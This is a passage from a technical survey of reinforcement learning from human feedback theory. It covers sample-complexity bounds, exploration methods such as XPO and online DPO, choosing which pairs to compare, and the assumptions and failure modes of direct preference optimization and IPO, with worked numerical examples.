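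Two limitations matter for neural networks. First, the max–min problem is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues propose a relaxed version for practical use. Second, the true reward must belong to the class. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that if it does not, part of the error may remain no matter how much data is collected, and the usual confidence bound does not automatically apply to networks whose features and output layer are trained together.

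### Removing the exponential factor

Zhan and colleagues' bound also contains the factor 1/γ². Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain where it comes from. Data determine win probabilities, and dividing an error in a win probability by the slope of σ gives the resulting error in reward. For an even match the slope is 0.25, so an error of 0.001 in the probability shifts the reward gap by 0.004. At a gap of 7, the same error shifts it by more than 1. They argue that large gaps are realistic for questions with a single correct answer, since almost every rater prefers the correct response.

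The remedy is to compare responses that nearly always win against stronger opponents. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. In each stage, the policy in training generates one response and a fixed sampler, initially π_ref, generates its opponent. The policy learns to beat the sampler about as often as the best policy would. When the sampler is much worse than the best policy, this guarantees a constant improvement over the sampler. The trained policy then becomes the next stage's sampler. After about R stages, the opponents are close enough to the best response for comparisons to be informative again.

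The total is of order dR⁷/ε² comparisons, up to logarithms and the size of the reward class. This was the first bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in R, and it disproved a conjecture that exponential dependence on R was unavoidable. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than 1/γ² only when R is above a threshold between 6 and 7. At that threshold, the best response beats the worst about a thousand times for each loss. The method needs fresh human judgments at every stage, which a fixed dataset can't supply. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, and that β becomes very small as the data grow.

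The experiments give little evidence about whether R matters in practice. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with a reward model in place of human raters. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for DPO repeated on new data.

The exponential problem is in the earlier online algorithms themselves, not only in their proofs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. One existing method, VPO, gives extra credit to responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a baseline. If the best response does not come up in the first round, VPO mostly compares the two bad ones with each other, which never resolves how they relate to the best one. With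 probability at least 0.16, it remains far from optimal for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, which is more than 200 million when R/β = 20.

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its regret is polynomial in R and in the number of responses, but grows with the number of rounds as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) instead of √T. The exponent is close to 1/2 for β = 0.02 and equals 2/3 for β = 1. They conjecture that removing the exponential unavoidably makes regret grow faster than √T. The bound is smaller when π_ref roughly agrees with human preferences. Their theorem covers a single prompt with a separate reward for each response, so it does not yet apply to language models.

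Other bounds are exponential in 1/β instead. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyzes a learner that adds no exploration bonus, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from its bound. Regret on the KL-penalized objective then grows only with powers of log T, but under Bradley–Terry preferences a factor of e^(2/β) remains. This factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. Li and Yan put InstructGPT's best values of β at 0.01 to 0.02, where the factor exceeds 10^43.

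Another way to avoid this problem is to change the measure of success. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) belongs to a line of work that bounds preference regret, which is the loss in win probability rather than in reward. This avoids dividing by the slope of σ but gives a weaker guarantee. If the opponent has reward 0, the best response 10 and the learned response 5, the loss in win probability is 0.007 while the loss in reward is 5. That difference in reward may not matter if the reward is only a device for describing choices, since it almost never changes a choice, but it matters a great deal if the reward stands for how much harm or benefit an answer does.

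For fixed datasets, Zhan and colleagues partly remedy this by asking raters to compare single actions. The relevant range is then how much one action can affect the total reward, which can be much smaller than the range of rewards for whole trajectories. But raters must judge each action assuming that everything after it goes as well as possible, which is hard when comparing two unfinished sentences.

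### Choosing which pairs to compare

The learner would avoid the four-action failure if it could request a second comparison of B with C. Zhu and colleagues suggest requesting the pair whose feature difference has the largest starred norm. In their example, this rule would next pick a pair such as A and C, which tests the neglected first weight.

Choosing which pairs to compare is a problem of optimal experimental design, which statisticians have studied for decades. Liu and colleagues write the information in one comparison as p(1 − p)·zzᵀ, where z is the feature difference and p the win probability. A comparison is therefore more useful when the responses' features differ a lot and the outcome is uncertain. A D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of the total information, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for θ. Suppose there are two features,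 correctness and warnings, and a budget for 100 comparisons between evenly matched responses. If every pair differs equally in both features, the determinant is zero. If 50 pairs differ by 1 in correctness alone and 50 by 1 in warnings alone, it is 12.5 × 12.5, or about 156.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes D-optimal design as particularly popular among these methods. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines experimental design with randomized exploration for agents that must reach a situation before anyone can compare what they do there. Language models don't have this difficulty because they can respond to any prompt directly.

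The information in a comparison also depends on the rater. Suppose a rater prefers the higher-reward response with probability σ(κ·gap), where the choice sharpness κ measures how closely choices follow rewards. For an even match, the information is proportional to κ², so one comparison from a rater with κ = 2 is as informative as four from raters with κ = 1. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the pair and the rater together.

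The pessimistic bound, however, depends on the data only through the direction of the best policy's features relative to v, so comparisons that sharpen other weights may be wasted. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore allocates comparisons according to their effect on the final policy's suboptimality under the KL-penalized objective. In all such designs, the most useful pairs depend on the unknown θ, so designers substitute a current estimate. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how well this works when the reward comes from a deep network.

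### Confidence intervals for rewards

Pessimism requires a radius f, but the theorem gives it only up to an unspecified constant, so a developer would have to tune it. Classical statistics gives an explicit margin of error for any reward gap, because for large n, θ̂ is approximately normal around θ with a variance equal to the inverse of the total information. If raters compare two equally good responses 100 times, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±0.4. If the true gap is 5, the same formula gives ±2.4, which still understates the uncertainty. In about half of such experiments the weaker response never wins, and the maximum-likelihood gap is then infinite unless the analyst bounds the rewards.

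These intervals come from problems with a fixed list of items, such as sports teams, and independent comparisons. In RLHF, the model keeps generating new responses, the learner may choose pairs based on earlier answers, and raters differ. Liu and colleagues stress that valid intervals must account for the resulting dependence and for errors in the preference model.

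## Is learning from comparisons harder than learning from rewards, and must the model explore?

A learner that can request new judgments isn't limited to the responses in a fixed dataset. Theorists already had many algorithms for learners that explore and see a numerical reward for everything they try. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that those algorithms mostly still work when people only compare, though they require additional human answers. Their method relies on the reinforcement-learning algorithm to explore, but the algorithms that developers run on language models explore very little.

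### Asking people only when the answer is in doubt

Wang and colleagues place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the raters. The algorithm tries responses (or, more generally, sequences of actions) and expects a number for each. The interface stores a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed response b, which a random policy generates at the start. When the algorithm needs the reward of a response a, the interface does the following:

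1. If a already has a label, it returns the same number again.
2. If not, it computes r(a) − r(b) under every plausible reward function. When all the values nearly agree, it returns one of them and asks nobody.
3. When they disagree, raters compare a with b many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting σ, returns that gap, and discards the reward functions that fit the collected gaps badly.

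Suppose the ordinary algorithm needs N samples to find a policy with suboptimality at most ε, and that it still succeeds if every reward it receives is wrong by up to g(ε). With the interface it succeeds, with high probability, from the same N samples. The number of human comparisons is of order

d²/(α²·g(ε)²),

up to logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which is about the number of features when rewards are linear. The slope α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps, so under the Bradley–Terry model it equals the γ in Zhu and colleagues' error bound.

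The formula multiplies the number of responses people are asked about by the number of answers needed for each. The interface asks about at most d responses, because it queries people only when it can't predict a new response's reward from the earlier ones. For each of these responses, it must estimate the reward gap to within about g(ε)/√d to keep the combined error of d labels small enough. A change of 1 in the reward changes the win probability by at least α, so this accuracy takes about d/(α²·g(ε)²) answers per response.

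The formula does not include N, so the number of human answers depends only on how complicated the reward is, even if an algorithm tries a million responses. That number can still be large. With ten features and g(ε) = 0.1, it is about 260,000 when reward gaps reach 1 and 4.9 million when they reach 3, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the first case, raters would have to answer each of ten questions about 26,000 times, and the theorem assumes that every answer is an independent draw. A person asked the same question twice will probably give the same answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings, because they think an evaluator is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

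A second algorithm in the paper, P-OMLE, uses one comparison per round and updates the plausible set through the likelihood. In one class of problems, the number of human answers needed then grows with d instead of d³. The factor 1/α² remains in both algorithms and can grow exponentially with the length of the task, partly because the opponent b never changes, so a good policy's responses win nearly every comparison. Wang and colleagues conjectured that a more local measure of slope could ease the problem. Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO algorithm, which replaces its opponents with stronger ones, later removed the exponential factor in a related setting.

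The result that comparisons are no harder to learn from than rewards is relative to algorithms designed for noisy environments. A learner that could observe exact reward gaps would do far better. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that a limited number of exact gaps determines a linear reward completely. With 4,096 features, 4,096 suitably varied pairs would be enough, against the 1.6 million comparisons estimated earlier for a suboptimality of 0.1. For more general reward classes, they prove that the error falls as 1/n with exact gaps and as 1/√n with choices, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times the data with exact gaps and a hundred times with choices. Developers can get exact gaps from a trained reward model, but these gaps carry over any mistakes the model made when it learned from people, and the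 error bound in the theorem cannot fall below the error this causes.

### When no number of comparisons is enough

The interface requires that σ be known and have a positive slope everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that neither condition can simply be dropped.

Their example without noise is the easier one. Suppose a risky suggestion leads to outcome A for half of users and to outcome C for the other half, while a cautious suggestion always leads to B. Raters always prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Two sets of rewards fit these choices perfectly:

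| Outcome | First set of rewards | Second set of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average for the risky suggestion | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the first set the cautious suggestion is better, and under the second the risky one is. More comparisons cannot settle the matter, because every answer is already certain under both. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, they could. The first set predicts that A beats B 62% of the time and that B beats C 73% of the time, and the second predicts the reverse. The raters' inconsistency is the only thing in the data that shows how large a gap is. (A rater could also compare the two suggestions as gambles, but in this model raters see only outcomes.)

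The other lemma concerns an unknown σ. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The logistic σ fits these probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 for A, B and C. A different σ, made of straight lines, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If the risky suggestion now leads to A with probability 0.61 and to C with probability 0.39, its average reward is slightly negative under the logistic σ and slightly positive under the other. (The published example swaps these two probabilities.) So even someone who knew all the win probabilities exactly could not tell which action is best.

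This is a practical worry because nobody knows the true σ of human raters, and the Bradley–Terry formula is a convenient assumption. However, the margin in the example is tiny, and both examples depend on actions with random results. A language model answering a single prompt can give the response that beats all the others, which requires knowing only their order. Gap sizes matter once training includes a KL penalty, because the probabilities in the best policy then depend on them. They also matter when a policy has to accept worse answers on some prompts to get better ones on others.

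### Online DPO and passive exploration

Wang and colleagues note that one could instead learn the whole reward function first, as Ouyang and colleagues did. But without good existing data, collecting the comparisons needed to learn it requires solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

Online DPO is a common way to collect new comparisons for a language model. DPO treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the policy's own reward function and fits it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. In each round of the online version, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a rater picks one, and DPO refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. New kinds of responses appear only because the policy samples at random. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail for a very long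 time.

Their example has one prompt and two responses. The good response has reward 1 and the other has reward 1/2. The reference policy gives the good response with probability e^(−1/(8β)). The class Π contains only two policies, π_ref and the best policy under the KL penalty. As long as both sampled responses are the ordinary one, the rater compares a response with itself. Such a comparison has no information, both policies fit the data equally well, and DPO may keep π_ref. The theorem states that for every β below about 0.087, with constant probability, all policies in the first

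½·e^(1/(8β))

rounds remain at least 1/8 below the optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

For β = 0.01 the exponent is 12.5. The reference policy gives the good response about once in 268,000 tries, and the bound is about 134,000 rounds. The chance of never seeing the good response in those rounds is about 37%. The loss at this β is about 0.375, larger than the theorem's 1/8, because always giving the good response would earn 1 minus a penalty of 0.125, while π_ref earns 0.5.

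The bound falls quickly as β grows, to 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and 6 at β = 0.05. This is because Xie and colleagues chose a different π_ref for each β, making the good response as rare as it can be while still clearly worth its penalty, and not because DPO learns more slowly when β is small. When β is small, even very rare responses are worth aiming for, and a learner that relies on chance to produce them has to wait very long. Offline DPO and versions that collect comparisons in large batches also fail on this example.

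A round here is one comparison on one prompt. InstructGPT's raters produced between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, so a real learner would never get near 134,000 comparisons on one prompt. It would have to learn about rare good responses from similar responses to other prompts, which is impossible in the example because it has only one prompt.

### XPO

To remedy this, Xie and colleagues propose optimism, the opposite of the pessimism that works for fixed data. The learner assumes the most favourable reward that the data allow and acts on it, because it can check that assumption with new comparisons. It then either earns a high reward or learns from the comparison that the assumption was wrong.

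Their algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO objective. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from π_ref. The new policy is the one that minimizes

w·Σ log π(response from π_ref) + (DPO loss on all comparisons so far),

where w sets the strength of the optimism. The first term is smaller for policies that give π_ref's responses less probability. XPO therefore favours policies that move away from what π_ref would say, as long as they fit the comparisons about equally well.

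It is not obvious why this counts as optimism. The link is the formula for the best policy π* under the KL penalty. Rearranged, it reads

r(a) − β·log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) = V* for every response a,

where V* is the highest value of the penalized objective that any policy can reach on this prompt. If we put another policy into the left side, we can read the result as the value which that policy implies is attainable. Giving a reference response less probability raises this implied value. The added term thus selects the policy that implies the highest attainable value among those that fit the data.

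In the two-response example with β = 0.01, the two policies still fit the data equally well after one uninformative round. On the ordinary response, π_ref implies a value of 0.5 and the best policy implies 0.875, so XPO switches to the best policy and tries the good response in the second round.

The guarantee is that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best of the policies produced is below the optimum of the penalized objective by at most about

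(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)/T),

up to logarithms. V is a bound on β·|log(π/π_ref)| over all policies in Π. The coverability C_cov measures how well one ideal data distribution could cover the whole class. One looks for the distribution μ that makes the largest ratio π/μ, over all responses and all policies in Π, as small as possible, and C_cov is that ratio. In the two-response example it is at most 2, because a μ that gives each response half the time covers everything, although the coverage coefficient of the best policy relative to π_ref is about 268,000. The formula contains no factor that is exponential in 1/β, and XPO does not need to know μ.

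The result assumes Bradley–Terry choices and a class that contains the best policy. Three features limit what it says about language models:

- The number of comparisons grows with the square of e^(2R), which is about 55 at R = 1 and 163,000 at R = 3.
- If Π contains a policy for every possible response, C_cov equals the number of responses, which exceeds 10^500 for 100 tokens. The bound is useful only when the class restricts which unfamiliar responses a policy can favour. Most text that π_ref would never produce is nonsense, and without such a restriction an optimistic learner would try a great deal of it.
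- The objective has many local optima in general, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to solve as β approaches zero, which is where the theory says exploration is most needed.

The experiment started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. In each of three rounds, a preference model, rather than people, compared two responses to each prompt. The control used the same procedure with w = 0, which is DPO repeated on new data. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks on which another language model judges the answers, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

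| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Earlier model trained on the best and worst of eight responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO scores about 2 points higher than DPO on both chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues caution that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the difference could be chance. Passive exploration alone produced about 18 of the 20 points gained on AlpacaEval. For the model in the last row, developers generated four times as many responses and compared the best with the worst, a simple way to find unusual responses without any bonus.

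The experiment is also a weak test of the theory. It used β = 0.1, which is outside the range of the lower bound. It sampled both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn can prevent proper exploration when β is small, even if π_ref covers the good responses well. It also set the weight w to zero in the third round. XPO's lead over repeated DPO was even smaller in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't change this assessment much.

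Bonuses of this type can also fail in theory. In Li and Yan's example, VPO keeps comparing two bad responses with each other. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also describes how exploration bonuses can fail, and derives a condition on the bonus's derivatives under which the bonus pushes the policy towards responses it has rarely visited.

### How sampling from the current policy improves the data

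The lower bound doesn't explain why repeated DPO did well in that experiment without any bonus, but Kim and colleagues offer an explanation. Earlier theory treated coverage as a fixed property of π_ref. In online training, the policy that generates the data changes every round, and if it gets closer to the best policy, its data also cover the best policy better.

They measure coverage with a coefficient C, the smallest number such that the variance of every combination of features under the target policy is at most C times its variance under the policy that generates the data. Suppose the target adds a warning to half of its answers and π_ref adds one to 1%. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so C is about 25 for this feature. If one round of training raises the share of warnings to 20%, the variance rises to 0.16 and C falls to about 1.6. The same number of comparisons in the next round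 is far more informative about warnings.

The proof turns this into a recursion. The squared error after a round is proportional to C at the current policy, divided by the number of comparisons in that round. If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to the target, C falls, which makes the next error smaller still. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

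For an error of at most ε in the policy's weights θ, and ignoring constants and the number of features, the requirements are

- offline: C/ε² comparisons from π_ref, which no offline method can improve on in the worst case;
- online: the larger of B²/ε² and C·log(B/ε), where B is the largest length that θ may have.

With C = 10,000, B = 9 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million comparisons offline and 45,000 online. Kim and colleagues call the difference exponential, which is true of the factor that multiplies C. The online total still grows as 1/ε² when ε is very small, but C no longer multiplies that term. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how C grows, they find that the middle batches can be small, so most of the comparisons should come at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision is needed.

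This result does not conflict with the lower bound on passive exploration, which concerns how long it may take before the data contain a useful signal. The result describes how fast learning goes after that. The first batch must still contain on the order of C comparisons, as Kim and colleagues stress, citing Xie and colleagues. In the two-response example C is enormous, so the process never starts.

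They also show that well-chosen offline data can replace most of the rounds. Half of the pairs in each batch come from the current policy, and half come from a fixed sampler computed before training. The sampler follows a G-optimal design, which chooses prompts and responses to minimize the largest uncertainty about any prediction. Two rounds are then enough, each with about d·B²/ε² comparisons for d features, and the number no longer depends on C. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier method needed about d rounds and had to recompute its exploration policy after each one. But their design requires solving an optimization problem over all responses for every prompt, which is impossible for text without some shortcut. They leave the dependence on the number of prompts to future work.

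In their experiments, reward models again took the place of raters. On a summarization task, DPO with new data improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and then got worse. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct and β = 0.05, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 over three rounds. Three passes over offline data gave 41.3. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, but the online learner received newly labelled pairs in every round while the offline learner reused old ones. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more labels rather than better coverage. A fairer test would give both learners the same number of labels.

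### Does a strong starting model need to explore?

The reference policy in Xie and colleagues' example is a bad starting point, and one can object that deployed models start from a much better one. Developers use supervised fine-tuning partly to make good answers likely before they collect comparisons. If π_ref gives the best response to a prompt with probability 1/100, then 50 pairs contain it at least once with probability 63%, and coverage improvement can be enough from there.

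Two of the theoretical results on greedy learners seem to support the objection. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves one of them, a slowly growing regret bound for a learner with no bonus. But that bound has a factor exponential in 1/β, so it is consistent with 134,000 wasted rounds at β = 0.01.

The other is the bounded total regret in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, which depends on measuring regret only for the response that the learned reward ranks highest, and not for the random responses that the policy generates during training. By the same measure, offline learning from π_ref needs only about log(1/ε) comparisons. Both results require the best response to beat every other by a fixed margin under every reward function in the class. A bounded total can still be large. For example, a learner that loses 0.5 in each of 134,000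 rounds and nothing afterwards has a total loss of 67,000. A reward model that ranks the right response first is also of little use if the language model almost never generates that response.

The experiments favour the objection more clearly than the theorems do. In both sets of experiments, sampling from the current policy produced large gains by itself, and the bonus in XPO added an amount too small to distinguish from chance. But these benchmarks reward better versions of answers that the starting model can already give, so they provide little evidence about rare ones. Xie and colleagues wanted a model to find proofs or programs that nobody would expect from π_ref but that a rater can recognize as correct. How much exploration this requires depends on how rarely π_ref produces anything close to a correct answer, which varies by task. The model trained on eight responses per prompt suggests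 that an easy first step would be to generate more responses per prompt and show raters only the most promising ones, but this would not be enough by itself if only one response in 268,000 were good.

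## What does direct preference optimization assume, and when does it fail?

Online DPO and XPO both treat β·log(π/π_ref) as a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this substitution from the KL-penalized objective and shows that DPO has the same solution as two-stage RLHF. That result assumes that the policy can take any form and that training finds the exact minimum, neither of which holds in real training.

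### The derivation

Let w be the response that the rater preferred and l the other one.

1. Start from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, π(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/β)/Z. Computing the normalizing constant Z would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is hopeless for text.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z.
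3. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains is r(w) − r(l) = β·m, where the margin m is log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)).
4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, w therefore beats l with probability σ(βm), and maximum likelihood means minimizing −log σ(βm), summed over the comparisons.

This loss contains only the policy, the reference policy and the data, so DPO generates no text during training. The substitution also loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function equals β·log(π/π_ref) for some policy once we add a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

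### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1 and π_ref gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 2% and the Zuma answer 8%. Training starts at π = π_ref, so m = 0, the predicted win probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. The update raises log π(w) and lowers log π(l), each with weight β·σ(−βm) = 0.05.

Suppose that after some training both answers have a probability of 4%. The first answer's probability has doubled and the second's has halved, so m = 1.39. The loss is now 0.626 and the weight 0.047. As when fitting a reward model, pairs the model orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

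A loss of 0.626 is still far from the optimum. If raters prefer the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, and the best margin is 1/β = 10. At that margin, the model's odds of giving the Ramaphosa answer rather than the other would go from 4 to 1 against to about 5,500 to 1 in favour.

### When the two methods agree

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model, but its agreement with RLHF doesn't require raters to follow that model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proved that both methods reach the same policy whenever some finite reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, so if the model describes raters badly, the resulting error is the same for both.

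In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO did better than RLHF with PPO. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize forum posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a second task, the true reward was a classifier's score of how positive a film review was. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from π_ref, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No method can beat exact optimization of the true reward, so this result is evidence that PPO optimized poorly in those runs and doesn't show that the DPO objective is better.

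### When the models are too small

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assumed unlimited data and perfect optimization, but not that the models can represent the ideal solution. They compared RLHF and DPO on the KL-penalized objective with the true reward.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
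|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

A weak reward model hurts RLHF because it loses information that the policy could have used. This is a realistic worry, since InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion.

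A weak policy class hurts DPO for a different reason, which is that the DPO loss weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. Suppose π_ref gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 1%, 49.5% and 49.5%, their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and β = 0.1. Suppose also that the model can represent only two policies. The first gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the second gives them 1%, 98% and 1%. The first scores 0.54 on the penalized objective and the second 0.44, so RLHF with the correct reward picks the first. DPO picks the second, because 49% of the pairs drawn from π_ref compare B with C and only 2% compare A with B or C. The loss therefore mostly measures how well a policy fits the preferences between B and C.

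Fresh data do not always improve DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO does no better than the offline version, even with a sampler designed to bring its objective close to that of RLHF. Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, though the models are tiny by current standards.

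### When data are limited

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the errors from n comparisons. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalization. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the suboptimality is of order

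- √(d_R/n) for RLHF,
- d_P/(βn) for DPO,

plus, for both, the reward lost because of the KL penalty, which is at most β times the divergence of the best policy from π_ref.

If the reward and the policy each have 100 features and β = 0.1, RLHF's term is 0.32 and DPO's is 1 at 1,000 comparisons. The terms are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and at a million they are 0.01 and 0.001. If the policy needs 1,000 features, DPO's term at 10,000 comparisons is 1, which is too large to guarantee anything. Lowering β reduces the loss from the penalty but raises this term. The best compromise is β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. RLHF's error has the same form, but with the reward's dimension instead of the policy's.

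DPO's apparent advantage at large n comes from the proofs. When reward and policy use the same features and π_ref belongs to the policy class, DPO and RLHF solve the same logistic regression and return the same policy, so their errors can't differ. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this linear setting. The difference in dimension is real, and so is another difference that Nika and colleagues find. If the best linear reward misses the true one by up to some fixed amount, the RLHF bound contains twice that amount however much data there is, whereas the extra error in the DPO bound vanishes if β shrinks as n grows.

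Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more complicated than a reward because a language model writes one token at a time. A reward model scores the finished response, but the probability of each token has to reflect how good the response is likely to be once it is finished. They proved a gap in error for two-token responses where the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this to reach a squared error of order k·log(d)/n, while the error for DPO is at least of order d/n.

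This is weaker evidence against DPO than it first appears. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in practice. With d = 4,096, the ratio between the two errors is only about 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The better rate also requires an estimator that directly limits the number of nonzero weights, which is computationally hard in general. For the efficient alternative, they prove an error bound of order √(k·log d/n). Their lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², and at that sample size the efficient estimator's bound is larger than DPO's, so the theorem shows no advantage for the efficient reward-learning method. Their experiment is more favourable to RLHF. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

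### Responses that always win

For DPO and RLHF to agree, the best-fitting reward must also be finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that it isn't when one response wins every comparison. Minimizing the DPO loss then drives m to infinity and the loser's probability to zero for any β, so the KL penalty no longer limits the policy.

Perfect records are normal because many preference datasets have only one label per pair. Even if only 80% of raters would choose w, a single label for w gives it a 100% win rate in the data. In the South African example, reducing the loss to 0.01 requires a margin of 46, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 10^20.

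RLHF would have the same problem if developers fitted the reward model perfectly. In practice they regularize it and it underfits, so rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early provides some of it.

The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the reward with the probability of beating a response from the policy that generated the data. That probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. The resulting loss for one comparison is

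(m − 1/(2β))².

IPO thus aims for a fixed margin m. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the slope of the DPO loss as −βσ(−βm), which is never zero, and that of the IPO loss as 2(m − 1/(2β)), which is zero at the target and positive above it, so training lowers m if it overshoots. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the odds in the South African pair move to about 37 to 1. If 80% of the labels on an isolated pair favour w, the loss at this β is lowest at a margin of 3.

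Suppose there are only two responses, π_ref gives each 50%, and one wins every comparison. IPO gives the winner 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at both. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained on three responses with one comparison per pair. DPO converged to the top response for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to π_ref when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work. The flaw in the DPO loss is a mathematical fact, but how much it matters depends on how long developers train.

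### Why preferred responses can become less likely

IPO sets a target for the margin between two responses, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities and not how far each probability moves from its value under π_ref.

If both answers in the South African example fall to 1% instead of moving to 4%, the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's falls to an eighth of its original value. So m is 1.39 and the DPO loss is 0.626 in both cases. But when both answers fall to 1%, their combined probability drops from 10% to 2%, and the other 8 percentage points go to responses outside this comparison.

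*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during successful training. Such a fall can be correct. In the example with responses A, B and C, B usually beats C, but the unrestricted optimum still lowers B from 49.5% to 25% because A is better than both. The paper calls displacement benign if the lost probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement occurred even in training on a single prompt with one-token responses.

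Researchers have proposed several causes, which can operate together:

- The two responses are often similar, so an update that lowers one tends to lower the other. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes this to how developers build preference datasets, and finds displacement on test data as well as training data.
- Lowering an unlikely token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token gains the most, and unlikely ones, possibly including the preferred one, lose. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews this "squeezing effect".
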